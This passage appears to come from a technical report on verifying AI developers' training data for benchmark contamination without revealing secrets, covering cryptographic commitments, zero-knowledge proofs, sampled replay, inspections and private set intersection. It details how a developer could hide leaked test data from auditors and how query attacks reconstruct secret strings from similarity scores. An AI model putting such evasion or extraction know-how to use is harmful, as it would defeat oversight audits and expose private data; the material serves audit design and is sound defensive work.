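1. The developer derives a random seed from the hashes of all the documents, and the seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one document afterward would produce a completely different order.
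2. The verifier tests for short-term memorisation. Models are temporarily better at predicting text they have just trained on, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the documents that supposedly came just before it.
3. The verifier retrains a few suspicious segments and compares the weights.

Testing 1% of the data for memorisation took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining. The method assumes a covert developer. It also requires the developer to trust the verifier with all its secrets, which a private protocol is supposed to avoid.

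A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. It convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for training. Anyone who produces a valid proof must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm produces the committed model. This holds even if the developer is malicious, as long as it can't break the cryptography.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) presents ZKAudit, a system with two stages. First, the developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights, and the developer returns the answer with a proof. The developer sees the function, so the auditor can't include secret questions in it. The auditor could instead use the first stage to tie the committed data to the model, then compare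 its questions with that data in a two-party protocol. ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, which some developers would refuse to disclose.

Some proofs assume that the data are authentic. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), for example, explicitly excludes a provider that forges the committed dataset, but in an audit that provider is the main worry. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) states that verification of training "is hollow without credible claims about the *data*".

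Proving every step is also extremely slow. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), two earlier systems, ZKAudit and Kaizen, needed 328 seconds per training step for a network with 3.5 million parameters and 882 seconds for one with 10 million, respectively. At Kaizen's rate, the 18,000 steps in Choi and colleagues' main experiment would take six months to prove, and their model, GPT-2, had twelve times as many parameters as the network Kaizen was used on.

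Liang and colleagues avoid this overhead by proving something narrower. The developer commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. From timings of the main operations, Liang and colleagues estimate that this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The proof can provide evidence of contamination, because a model trained on a test tends to predict its text unusually well, but the proof doesn't show which data the developer used. The auditor also has to show the developer the text, so the method is suitable only for questions the auditor is ready to retire.

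Two proposals from 2026 reduce the work of checking a training run by checking only a sample of it. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update to the weights in a signed chain of hashes. Each record contains a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the data. The system replays a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. Training a model with two billion parameters this way took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

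Liu and Sharma allow for a malicious trainer with full user-level control of its machines, but they assume it can't tamper with the program that keeps the record. In the fast version, only code obfuscation protects that program. That is a weak defence against a large AI developer, which has skilled engineers, owns the machines and can study the program for months. Proving the program's behaviour cryptographically would remove the assumption but would be slower.

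*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a system for much larger training runs. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the root of its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. It then commits to intermediate results as it trains. The auditor picks steps at random, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that each of those steps used the committed data and followed the procedure. Because a developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never happened, the auditor also installs devices that record the traffic between the developer's machines.

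The system's designers estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, whereas an earlier estimate found that existing zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000. Nobody has built the system. The designers list 13 unsolved problems and expect a proof of concept to take about three years. The design does not cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their weights for each token, although both are now common in frontier development.

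### Completeness: data that nobody declared

The auditor establishes sameness and use by checking data that the developer has declared. Completeness is harder to establish because it concerns data the developer hasn't declared. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls it "very difficult" to verify that a developer has reported all its training data.

A zero-knowledge proof of every training step, starting from agreed random weights, would show that a single run used only the committed data. Checking a sample of steps takes much less computation, but it works best for detecting large omissions from the committed data. It may miss a leaked test, which is tiny compared with a training set.

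Choi and colleagues' memorisation test doesn't work on undeclared text, because the verifier doesn't know what to test for. Retraining a segment reveals additions only if the verifier picks a segment that contains them. The smallest addition the researchers simulated was 5% of one segment, or about 25 million tokens. That is enough for 17 copies of MATH, the 5,000-problem test discussed earlier. They acknowledge that modest additions to a few segments would go undetected.

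Liu and Sharma detect additions much more reliably, with near-certainty at the amounts that earlier research found effective for poisoning a model. But their tests spread the hidden data evenly over the run, while a careful cheat would concentrate it in a few updates. At Choi and colleagues' batch size, one copy of MATH fits into three updates, so replaying 1% of updates would catch it only 3% of the time. A hundred copies, about the number that sharply raised scores in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, would fill 285 updates and be caught 94% of the time. Smaller amounts may still matter, since Spiesberger and colleagues needed few reworded items to raise scores.

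Accounting for computing power has a similar limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a security processor attached to each AI chip that could support negative claims, such as a developer's claim that it did not perform certain operations. If declared work explains all the chips' activity, there is no time left for a secret training run. But in a run of ten trillion tokens, one copy of MATH is about one part in seven million, which is far too small to show up in such accounts.

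These methods also miss whatever happens outside the records. A developer could fine-tune the model on the leaked test after the audited run, so the auditor needs proofs for every stage up to the weights that users receive. The developer could also ask another model to write exercises based on the test, then commit only to the exercises, or train somewhere the auditor doesn't know about. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft plan for verifying AI treaties, agrees with a critic that undisclosed data centres would defeat the plan, and treats them as a political problem outside its scope.

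An auditor can also look for traces of the training data in the model itself, without relying on what the developer declares. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that selects likely training texts from a list while limiting the share of false identifications. To calibrate it, the auditor needs texts the model can't have seen, such as news published after its training ended.

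*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite claim, that a model did not train on a given dataset. The test compares the probabilities that two models give to each token. The rankings of these probabilities agree more closely if neither model has seen the dataset than if one has. The test correctly ruled out training for every dataset tried, without false positives.

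This is the most direct technical evidence of completeness, but it covers only the texts the auditor thinks to test. It also needs the model's real token probabilities. If the developer runs the model, the developer sees the auditor's texts and can return altered probabilities.

The table below shows which needs each method meets.

| Method | Sameness | Use | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash tree published before training | Yes | No | No |
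| Arc, with an honest outsider in the training | Yes | Yes | For that run |
| Choi and colleagues' transcript | Yes | Mostly | Large additions only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Yes | Yes | For that run |
| *Training Witnesses* | Yes | Very likely | Depends on how many updates the hidden data affect |
| Statistical tests on the model | No | Partly | Only for texts the auditor tests |

### Inspectors, whistleblowers and penalties

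Human inspectors can look for undeclared data in places the cryptographic methods don't cover. They can follow the data pipeline from storage to the training job, read access logs, and ask why a folder is missing from the commitment. They can also multiply the number of updates by the batch size to get the number of tokens the model processed, which should match the size of the committed dataset, allowing for repeats. This check would expose a large omission unless the developer skipped an equal amount of declared data.

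The developer also produces the logs, so they are much better evidence if it committed to them when it made them. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* takes this approach. Devices on the network capture evidence, and auditors later examine random samples of the committed records on isolated machines.

Inspectors remember what they see, so inspection undermines the secrecy that the protocol was meant to protect. Lawfare argues that software is safer than human inspectors because both sides can check beforehand that it won't keep anything it doesn't need. Inspectors should therefore probably examine file names, sizes and job records before asking to read any training text.

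Reviews of public documents are less intrusive but weaker. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) scores these summaries for completeness, accuracy and consistency with the provider's other documents. This can expose a vague or contradictory summary, but it would miss a file that the provider left out of every document.

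A whistleblower can provide direct evidence of an omission, because the engineers who prepared the data may know what the developer left out. But an auditor can't count on one coming forward, so penalties have to be large enough to make up for the low chance of detection. Under the rule for covert security given earlier, if a developer gains $50 million by hiding contamination, the penalty must exceed $450 million when the chance of getting caught is 10%, and $4.95 billion when it is 1%.

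Commitments make such penalties easier to enforce. Suppose an engineer gives a regulator a leaked exam file and a job log showing that the developer trained on it. If the developer had only promised that its data were clean, it could claim that the file belonged to an abandoned experiment. But if it had published a root and its leaves, and signed a statement that the root covered all the data for this model, a court could order it to identify the file's leaf. If the file has no leaf and the log is genuine, the signed statement was false.

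## What the result itself gives away

Even if both parties follow the protocol and submit their real data, each can learn something about the other's data from the result, as the seven-letter DNA example showed. One answer about a long document reveals little, but an auditor with 500 questions can learn more from the combined answers.

### How much one answer can reveal

If the developer's string has n letters, its edit distance from another string of the same length is a whole number from 0 to n. There are therefore n + 1 possible answers, and each carries at most log<sub>2</sub>(n + 1) bits of information. Submitting a longer or shorter string doesn't increase the number of possible answers.

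For a 4,000-letter DNA string, the limit is just under 12 bits per answer. If the letters are random, the string contains 8,000 bits, so an auditor needs at least 669 answers to recover it. *Recovery from Non-Decomposable Distance Oracles* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the same counting argument to show that no method can recover every n-bit string from fewer than roughly n/log n distances.

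Recovering predictable text takes fewer answers. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter for a reader who knows the preceding text. At that rate, 335 answers could be enough for a 4,000-letter document.

### Reading a string letter by letter

An auditor can extract a string by submitting invented ones. Suppose the developer's string is ATCGA and x is a symbol that doesn't occur in it. The auditor submits xxCxx and gets a distance of 4. Substituting all five letters would take 5 edits, so the developer's third letter must be C. A C anywhere else wouldn't lower the distance, because aligning it would take extra insertions and deletions. The auditor then submits xGxxx and gets 5, which rules out G as the second letter, even though G is the fourth.

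Testing three letters at each position reveals a whole DNA string, so a string of 4,000 letters takes up to 12,000 queries. This is far more than 669 because each answer has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit.

The developer could refuse to accept x, but Hu and colleagues recover any binary string of up to n bits without a spare symbol, in at most n + 2 queries. They first find the string's length. They then submit a string of zeros, and then the same string with one 0 changed to a 1. The distance falls by one if the secret has a 1 in that position, and otherwise doesn't fall. With a spare symbol, n + 1 queries are enough, and the attacker can choose them all before seeing any answers.

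Goodrich (2009), in *Learning Character Strings via Mastermind Queries, with a Case Study Involving mtDNA*, named this kind of attack after the board game Mastermind, in which one player guesses a hidden row of coloured pegs from the scores of earlier guesses. He used alignment scores, which count the letters two strings have in common in the same order. For ATCGA, his method works as follows:

1. The attacker submits AAAAA, CCCCC, GGGGG and TTTTT. The scores show that the string has two As and one of each other letter.
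2. It starts with T and tries to add C. CT scores 1, so those letters don't occur in that order. TC scores 2, so they do.
3. It tries G in each position, and finds that TCG scores 3.
4. It adds the two As in the same way and reaches ATCGA, after 14 queries in all.

For a string of N letters from an alphabet of K, Goodrich states a limit of (N + 2)K queries, but his proof gives a slightly lower limit of (N + 1)K.

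Goodrich says that his attacks apply equally to edit distance, because subtracting the distance from the two strings' combined length and halving the result gives the alignment score. This formula is exact only if a substitution counts as two edits. For the one-letter strings A and C, whose ordinary edit distance is 1, it gives an alignment score of 1/2, but the true score is 0.

The method above still works with ordinary edit distance. Hu and colleagues prove that the distance between two strings equals the difference in their lengths exactly when deletions alone can turn one into the other. The attacker can therefore test whether TC occurs in order in ATCGA by checking whether the distance is 3.

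An attacker who knows roughly what the string looks like needs far fewer queries. Goodrich simulated attacks on 1,000 human mitochondrial DNA sequences, using a public reference sequence of 16,568 letters. The sequences differed from it by an average of 28 substitutions and about two insertions or deletions. The attacker knows where people's sequences tend to vary, and finds the actual differences by repeatedly halving the list of possible places. The average attack took 536 queries, and 90% finished within 875. For a random DNA string of that length, an attack would need at least 2,365 queries.

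These simulations used alignment scores, so the numbers might differ somewhat for ordinary edit distance. The results still cast doubt on a 2025 statement by Gao and colleagues that they knew of no practical attack based on leaked edit distances or other similarity measurements. They were defending the extra number that their protocol, SecurED, reveals in a single run, and one run does reveal little. But as a general claim about similarity scores, the statement leaves out attacks published up to 16 years earlier.

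Protection against malicious parties doesn't stop these attacks either, because xxCxx is as valid an input as any other string.

### Answering only yes or no

Agreeing to reveal only whether the distance is within a threshold doesn't help if the threshold is loose. With a threshold of 4 edits, xxCxx gets a yes and xGxxx gets a no, so the auditor learns exactly what it did before.

A tight threshold, such as the 10% suggested earlier for near-duplicates, gives much better protection. For a long document, a string made up almost entirely of x's is always too far away, so the answer is "no" whichever letter the auditor tests. The auditor must first find a string within the threshold.

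*Exploit the Leak* (Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many queries an attack takes on binary strings, where distance is the number of positions that differ. With n bits and a threshold of t, an attacker needs up to about 2<sup>n−t</sup> queries to find a string within the threshold, and then at most n + 2t to recover the secret. For 100 bits and a threshold of 10, the search takes up to about 2<sup>90</sup> queries, which is infeasible, but the recovery takes at most 120. If the system revealed exact distances, about 200 queries would be enough for the whole attack. Refusing to answer when the strings are too far apart doesn't help, because the attacker can interpret silence as a no.

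An auditor who already has a similar text can skip the infeasible search. Suppose the secret is ATCGA, the threshold is 2 edits, and the auditor has ATCTA, which is one edit away. The auditor replaces letters with x until the answer changes. The answer is yes for xTCTA, which is 2 edits away, and no for xxCTA, which is 3 away.

Starting from xTCTA, replacing one more correct letter with x changes the answer to no. The auditor tries xTxTA and gets a no, so the C is correct. It tries xTCxA and gets a yes, so the T in fourth place is wrong. Finally, it takes xxCTA, which is just outside the threshold, and tries other letters in fourth place. xxCGA gets a yes, so the correct letter there is G.

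A tight threshold therefore protects text that the auditor doesn't know, but may not protect the details of text that it nearly knows. For example, the training data might contain a hospital's standard letter with a patient's name and diagnosis filled in. An auditor with a blank copy of the letter is already within 10% of the filled-in version.

Yes-or-no answers give even less protection where near-matches are easy to find. Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, attacked face-recognition systems that store each face as a protected list of 512 numbers and reveal only whether a submitted face matches. In every setting they tested, they reconstructed at least 97.6% of the lists almost perfectly. This took more than 10,000 queries per face, or about 2,000 with an AI model that generates realistic faces. When the system revealed similarity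 scores, about 50 queries were enough.

If a system wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get a first match. Unrelated long documents are almost never within 10% of each other, so a threshold should protect unknown text much better than it protects faces.

### Screening and limiting the queries

The developer could require the auditor to commit to its whole test before the first comparison, and have a third party confirm that the questions are real. The commitment would prevent the auditor from choosing questions in response to earlier answers, but it is not enough alone, because Hu and colleagues' attack can use a list fixed in advance. The third party's check would exclude strings like xxCxx.

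Genuine inputs can also leak information. Rahimi and colleagues reconstructed a face from its similarity scores against about 60 real photographs of other people. Genuine test questions probably reveal much less about a document, because most of them are roughly the same distance from it.

*Inference Control for Privacy-Preserving Genome Matching* (Kerschbaum, Beck and Schönfeld, 2014) describes a system that lets a database owner refuse suspicious queries without seeing them. It works because attacks like Goodrich's submit many similar strings. The asker turns its genome into an array of 23,905 bits, and an error-correcting code usually converts similar arrays into the same code word. With each encrypted query, the asker sends a commitment to the code word and a zero-knowledge proof that the query and the code word come from the same genome. The owner refuses to answer if it has seen the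 same commitment before.

The method has no provable guarantee against reconstruction, and it rejects some honest queries. These rejections might seriously disrupt an audit, because a test often contains several versions of one problem. Repeated commitments would also show the developer which of the auditor's questions resemble each other.

An attacker can partly avoid detection by running many attacks from different random starting points and taking a majority vote on each letter. Kerschbaum and colleagues therefore also limit the total number of queries. In their example, about 35,000 queries would let the attacker get 75% of the letters right. That is 40 times as many as Goodrich's attack usually needed. But 75% is a poor measure of safety for mitochondrial DNA, because the public reference sequence already matches about 99.8% of a typical person's letters.

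A limit on queries to the data works only if it covers all auditors together. If each auditor had its own limit, several auditors could pool their answers, or one could register under several names. Goodrich also considers presenting the strings in a new random order each time, so that an attacker can't easily target the same one twice. This weakens the attack, but the attacker may still recognise a string from its scores.

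### Revealing only a count

The parties could instead use a private set intersection protocol that reveals only how many items they have in common. Companies use such protocols to measure, for example, how many people who saw an advertisement bought the product. A single count doesn't reveal which items match, but an attacker can find out by submitting different lists.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of this leak. Its attacks identified an average of 2.0 to 72.7 members of the other party's set, depending on the scenario. In simulated COVID-19 contact tracing, they found 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs. The better attack used the fact that people with certain features are more likely to be in the set.

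*AnonPSI* (Jiang, Du and Yan, 2023) studies attackers who can make only a few queries. Suppose an attacker has a list of eight people, three of them in the other party's set, and can run the protocol twice. The first run covers all eight and returns a count of 3. If the second run covers four of them, the attacker learns the status of 0.57 people on average. Covering two raises this to 0.93, and covering one always reveals that person's status.

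Some protocols prevent single-person queries by returning only counts above a minimum. An attacker can often get around this by submitting the full list, then submitting it again without one person. If the count falls by one, that person is in the other party's set.

*Learning from Functionality Outputs* (Falzon and Tang, 2025) describes attacks on the results of Private Join and Compute, a Google protocol that combines numbers attached to the items two parties have in common. One attack, which also works when a protocol reveals only the number of common items, needs about 2k log<sub>2</sub>(n/k) queries to find which k of n items are in the other party's set. An auditor with 10,000 documents could find which ten are in a developer's training data with about 200 queries. The attacker follows the protocol and can fix its queries in advance. Falzon and Tang found that removing unusual values,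 refusing to report small overlaps and adding a little noise were not sufficient defences.

Limiting the number of runs also fails if each run reveals too much. *PrivacyGo* (2025) points out that Private-ID, a matching protocol from Meta, lets the participants work out the size of the overlap for any subset of their records.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of data can affect the result. Adding, removing or changing that piece can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. Here ε is a privacy parameter, not the deterrence factor from earlier, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. A common method adds random noise with an average size of Δ/ε, where Δ is the most one piece of data can change the answer.

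Kerschbaum and colleagues argue that adding differentially private noise to the distance makes genome comparisons useless. Replacing a whole 4,000-letter string can change its distance from another by up to 4,000, so with ε = 1 the noise would average 4,000, as large as the largest possible distance. The parties could protect only single letters, for which noise averaging 1 is enough. But changing a 40-letter sentence could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e<sup>40</sup>, which is practically no protection.

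Counts tolerate noise much better. Suppose the auditor wants to know how many of the developer's files contain a near-copy of a test question. Removing one file changes this number by at most 1. With ε = 1, the noise averages 1 in size and is at most 3 in 95% of cases. A true count of 40 would usually appear as 37 to 43, which is accurate enough to show serious contamination, although the auditor couldn't distinguish one leaked file from none.

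The noise must also grow with the number of queries. If an auditor asks the same question 100 times and averages the answers, the error falls about tenfold. Keeping the total ε at 1 over 100 queries leaves only ε = 0.01 for each query, so the noise in each answer must average 100 in magnitude.

Both parties must help generate the noise, because otherwise the developer could choose noise that hides contamination. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) proposes adding dummy items to both sets so that accidental matches raise the count by a random amount. The reported overlap may then be too high but never too low, which is the safer error for an auditor. However, the construction assumes honest-but-curious parties.

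### A budget for a contamination audit

The parties can reduce the leakage most by choosing a less detailed result. Suppose an auditor compares 500 questions, each 500 characters long, with ten million training files of the same length (5 GB of text). The protocol can combine the five billion comparisons internally, and the table below shows the most that each type of result could reveal.

| Agreed result | Maximum information |
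|---|---|
| Exact distance for every question and file | 45 billion bits (5.6 GB) |
| Yes or no for every question and file | 5 billion bits (625 MB) |
| Yes or no for every question: is any file within 10%? | 500 bits |
| Number of questions with a near-copy | 9 bits |

The typical leakage is smaller because an expected answer reveals little information. If the auditor expects a near-copy for 1% of its questions, each yes-or-no answer reveals 0.08 bits on average, so the 500 answers together reveal about 40 bits.

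To set a budget, the developer can start with the shortest secret it needs to protect. Suppose one file contains a ten-digit phone number, which the auditor has a 1 in 10 billion chance of guessing. The count of contaminated questions has 501 possible values, from 0 to 500, so learning the count can multiply that chance by at most 501. If it could raise the chance further, the auditor could beat 1 in 10 billion without the audit by picking a count at random and acting as if it were right.

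After one audit, the auditor's chance of guessing the number is therefore at most about 1 in 20 million. After two audits of the same data it is at most 1 in 40,000, and after three, 1 in 80. After four, the calculation gives no guarantee. These bounds cover the worst case, so they hold for any attack, including ones nobody has invented. Genuine test questions would reveal far less about a phone number. The developer should count every audit of the same files towards a single limit, whoever carries it out, and treat a refusal or a crash as another possible answer.

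The auditor learns from a count of 40 that its test is compromised, but not which questions to replace. To identify those, it needs a yes or no for each question, which can reveal up to 500 bits. That is far too many for the phone-number calculation to guarantee anything, so the developer would have to rely on the tight threshold and on the questions being genuine.

The number of bits also doesn't measure how sensitive they are. A single yes can confirm that a developer trained on a particular novel, and in a copyright case that may matter more to the developer than thousands of bits about ordinary web pages. The third party that checks the auditor's questions should therefore make sure the auditor hasn't presented a passage from a book as a test item.

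## Measuring the overlap of two training sets

Before building the audit described in the previous section, the parties have to decide what counts as a match and find a way to avoid five billion comparisons.

### One question, five files

Suppose a secret test contains the question "find the sum of the first ten odd numbers", and a developer's training set contains these files:

1. find the sum of the first ten odd numbers
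2. find the sum of the first six odd numbers
3. homework for monday: find the sum of the first ten odd numbers and show your working
4. add the ten smallest positive odd integers
5. calcule la somme des dix premiers nombres impairs

The strictest definition of overlap counts only identical documents. Looser ones compare n-grams, also called shingles, which are runs of n consecutive words. The question has nine words and therefore seven three-word runs ("find the sum", "the sum of" and so on). If A is the set of runs in the question and B the set in a file, two common measures are

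Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, and containment = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

Jaccard similarity is the share of the distinct runs in either text that occur in both. Containment is the share of the question's runs that also occur in the file. The parties could also use edit distance and accept a match if the number of edits is at most 10% of the question's length, which allows up to four edits for a 41-character question.

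| File | Identical | Shared runs | Jaccard similarity | Containment | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 7 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | No | 4 | 0.4 | 57% | 3 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 0.5 | 100% | 43 |
| 4 | No | 0 | 0 | 0% | More than 4 |
| 5 | No | 0 | 0 | 0% | More than 4 |

The edit-distance rule accepts files 1 and 2, while a Jaccard threshold of 0.5 accepts files 1 and 3. File 3 contains the whole question, but an empty file would be closer in edit distance (41 edits). File 2 is within the limit although its answer is 36 instead of 100. None of the measures catches the paraphrase in file 4 or the translation in file 5. Such rewordings raised test scores in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments.

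Short runs such as "the sum of" appear in thousands of unrelated files, so developers often look for longer ones, such as the eight-token runs in the K2-Horizon scan. But the question has only two eight-word runs, and both include the word "ten", so a search for them would miss file 2.

When two whole collections are compared, the overlap percentage also depends on what the parties divide by. If one developer has 10 million documents, another has 100 million, and one million are in both, the overlap is 10% of the smaller collection, 1% of the larger one, and 0.9% by Jaccard similarity. If the owner of the smaller collection is considering buying the larger one, the useful figure is the share of it that would be new, which is 99%.

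An auditor who sets the threshold at a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 will miss text that leaves a clear trace in a model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned copies of Pythia-2.8B, a public language model, on news articles and applied a statistical test of whether a model had trained on a particular article. When a model had seen only near-duplicates of the article, the test still flagged the article as training data 99.7% of the time. The researchers then removed near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.8 or more and trained again. Variants with similarities between 0.5 and 0.7 stayed in the data, and because of them a simpler version of the test gave the wrong result in 92% of cases.

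Paraphrases misled that test only 10% of the time, compared with the 5% false-alarm rate it was set to allow. They may still be harmful, because the test measures how well a model predicts the exact wording, and a model can learn to solve a problem without learning its wording.

### A billion comparisons

Suppose an auditor has 1,000 test items and a developer has one million documents, all about 1,000 characters long. Comparing every item with every document takes a billion runs of an edit-distance protocol. Gao and colleagues measured 0.704 seconds and 255 MB per run for SecurED, so the full comparison would take 22 years and transfer 255 petabytes. A thousand machines could cut the time to about eight days of computing, but sending the data at 10 gigabits per second would still take six and a half years.

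These figures underestimate the time needed to compare text. SecurED's narrow band works because any two people's DNA is more than 99.5% identical. For unrelated documents, the band would have to cover over half the table instead of about 5%.

The fixed 10% band suggested earlier avoids this problem. With Zhu and Huang's efficient cells, it would take about 26 MB per pair. A billion pairs would still take about 26 petabytes, so the parties need a way to skip nearly all of them.

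### Why plain hashes are unsafe

The parties could each hash their documents and exchange the lists of hashes. Identical documents have identical hashes, so they would quickly find every exact match. But anyone who can guess a text can hash the guess and look for it in the other side's list. If a developer's files include a standard letter with a ten-digit phone number filled in, a modern graphics card could hash all 10 billion possible versions of that letter within minutes.

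Hashing every three-word run would be worse. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion possible runs, and the recipient could hash them all in about three and a half hours at 10 billion hashes per second. It could then join overlapping matches, such as "find the sum" and "the sum of", to rebuild the text. It could also keep the list and test new guesses against it for years.

Adding a random number to each document, as in the hash trees described earlier, doesn't help here because two parties with the same document would get different hashes and miss the match.

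### Private set intersection

Private set intersection, which can reveal the common items themselves or only their number, prevents offline guessing by using secrets from both parties. A simple count-only version works as follows:

1. The auditor hashes each item to a number, raises it to a secret power a, and sends the results.
2. The developer raises each of these to its own secret power b, shuffles them, and sends them back.
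3. The developer also hashes its own items, raises them to the power b, and sends them.
4. The auditor raises the developer's numbers to the power a and counts how many appear in both lists.

A shared item produces the same number whichever power is applied first. For example, suppose the item hashes to 4, a is 3, b is 5, and arithmetic is modulo 23. The auditor sends 4<sup>3</sup>, which is 18, and the developer returns 18<sup>5</sup>, which is 3. The developer also sends 4<sup>5</sup>, which is 12, from its own copy of the item, and the auditor calculates 12<sup>3</sup>, which is also 3. Real protocols use very large numbers or elliptic curves, so that nobody should be able to recover the power from the result.

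The shuffle in step 2 prevents the auditor from learning which of its items matched. Neither party can test a further guess alone, because that would require both a and b.

Private set intersection is fast enough for large collections. *PrivacyGo*, a system from TikTok for measuring advertising, handles two million records with three identifiers each in about two minutes at 100 megabits per second. At that rate, a billion records would take about 17 hours. The system compares the most reliable identifier first and removes matched records before comparing the next, so it counts no record twice. Two developers could match documents in the same way, first by their full text and then by their text ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

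### Turning similar texts into exact matches

Private set intersection would miss a match between two documents that differ by one letter. MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, addresses this by making similar texts likely to produce identical values.

Each party hashes every shingle in its text with the same hash function and keeps only the smallest value. The smallest value across both texts is equally likely to come from any of their distinct shingles. The two parties' minima are equal exactly when the shingle that produced this value occurs in both texts, so they are equal with probability J, the Jaccard similarity. The question and file 3 have 14 distinct shingles between them and share seven, so their minima are equal half the time.

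With k different hash functions, the share of equal minima is an estimate of J. Its standard error is

√(J(1 − J)/k).

If J is 0.5 and k is 128, the standard error is 0.044, so the estimate is usually within 0.09 of the truth. Halving the error takes four times as many hash functions.

This lets two developers estimate how much their whole collections overlap. Each treats a document as a single element and calculates 1,000 minima over its entire collection on its own machines. They then use a small secure computation to count how many of the 1,000 pairs are equal. The amount of data they exchange doesn't depend on the size of the collections. If J is 30%, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which is accurate enough for most purposes. If J is 0.9%, as in the example of the two developers, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points, so the estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.3%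 to 1.5%. The minima have to stay private because each one is the hash of a real document.

To find similar pairs of texts, the parties can group the minima into keys. With 128 minima in 32 groups of four, each text gets 32 keys, and two texts become candidates if they have at least one key in common. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − J<sup>4</sup>)<sup>32</sup>:

| Jaccard similarity | Chance of becoming a candidate |
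|---|---|
| 0.8 | Over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 3 million |

A 1,000-character question has about 180 words and 178 three-word runs. Replacing 20 scattered words breaks 60 of those runs and creates 60 new ones, which leaves a Jaccard similarity of 0.5. These replacements can take up to 100 character edits, the maximum under the 10% rule. So the filter catches most copies at the limit, and practically all with six or fewer replaced words. Doubling the number of keys would raise the 87% catch rate to 98%.

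The filter handles scattered typing errors badly. One wrong letter in every third word breaks every run, even though the edit distance is only about 60, so the filter could miss a badly scanned exam paper.

Jaccard similarity also works poorly when a short question appears inside a long page. If the page has 10,000 runs, including all 178 of the question's, the similarity is only 0.018. The developer must therefore cut long documents into passages about as long as the questions.

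### Fuzzy private set intersection

Fuzzy private set intersection looks for near-matches directly. Each party holds a set of points, each a list of numbers, and one party learns which of the other's points lie within a chosen distance of its own. Most protocols avoid comparing every pair by working in two phases, as Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching*. First, a coarse mapping labels every point. Nearby points always get the same label, and distant points usually get different ones. The parties then check the real distance only for pairs whose labels match.

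Yang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a related protocol in *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF*. The table below shows both groups' results. The distance threshold was 16 to 32 for Yang's group and 16 for the other. Distance here means the largest difference in any one coordinate.

| Protocol | Points on each side | Numbers per point | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
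| Yang and colleagues | 65,536 | 4 to 16 | 17 to 50 seconds | 0.9 to 5.5 GB |
| Hao and colleagues | 262,144 | 8 | 380 seconds | 6.5 GB |
| Hao and colleagues | 262,144 | 64 | 110 seconds | 6.8 GB |

Both groups ran the two parties on a single server with a simulated connection of 10 gigabits per second. Running time and data volume grow roughly in proportion to the number of points, so a million 64-number points on each side would take about seven minutes and 26 GB.

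Points with 64 coordinates took less time than points with eight because the protocol for them makes a much stronger assumption about the data. The eight-coordinate protocol divides space into cells, and its work grows with 2<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of coordinates, so it would be infeasible for 64. For the 64-coordinate points, Hao and colleagues therefore require any two points in the same party's set to be more than twice the threshold apart in every coordinate. With 262,144 points and a threshold of 16, each coordinate's values must span a range of more than eight million.

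Training data would break that rule. If a developer's collection contains two near-copies of a web page, their points will be close together in every coordinate. Even unrelated documents may have similar values in one coordinate.

The protocol in *Fuzzy PSI from Symmetric Primitives with Exact Logarithmic Dependence on Distance Threshold* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) only requires each point to be well separated from the others in one coordinate. Randomly generated points almost always meet that condition, but two near-copies still violate it. Each developer would therefore have to remove near-duplicates from its own collection first. Yang and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out how accurate these protocols are when the data violate such conditions.

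The protocols also don't measure edit distance, so the parties would have to turn each text into numbers, for example with an embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar numbers. This might catch the paraphrase and the translation that every measure in the first table missed. But embeddings usually have hundreds of coordinates, far more than the 64 in these tests. The parties would also have to agree that closeness under a particular model counts as overlap, which is harder to defend in a dispute than a count of edits.

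Fuzzy matching is also much less mature than exact matching. Zhang and colleagues found that a protocol published in 2025 leaked information about one party's points because it hid several values with the same random mask. An auditor should probably wait for such protocols to receive more scrutiny before trusting one with a secret test.

### Removing duplicates across several owners

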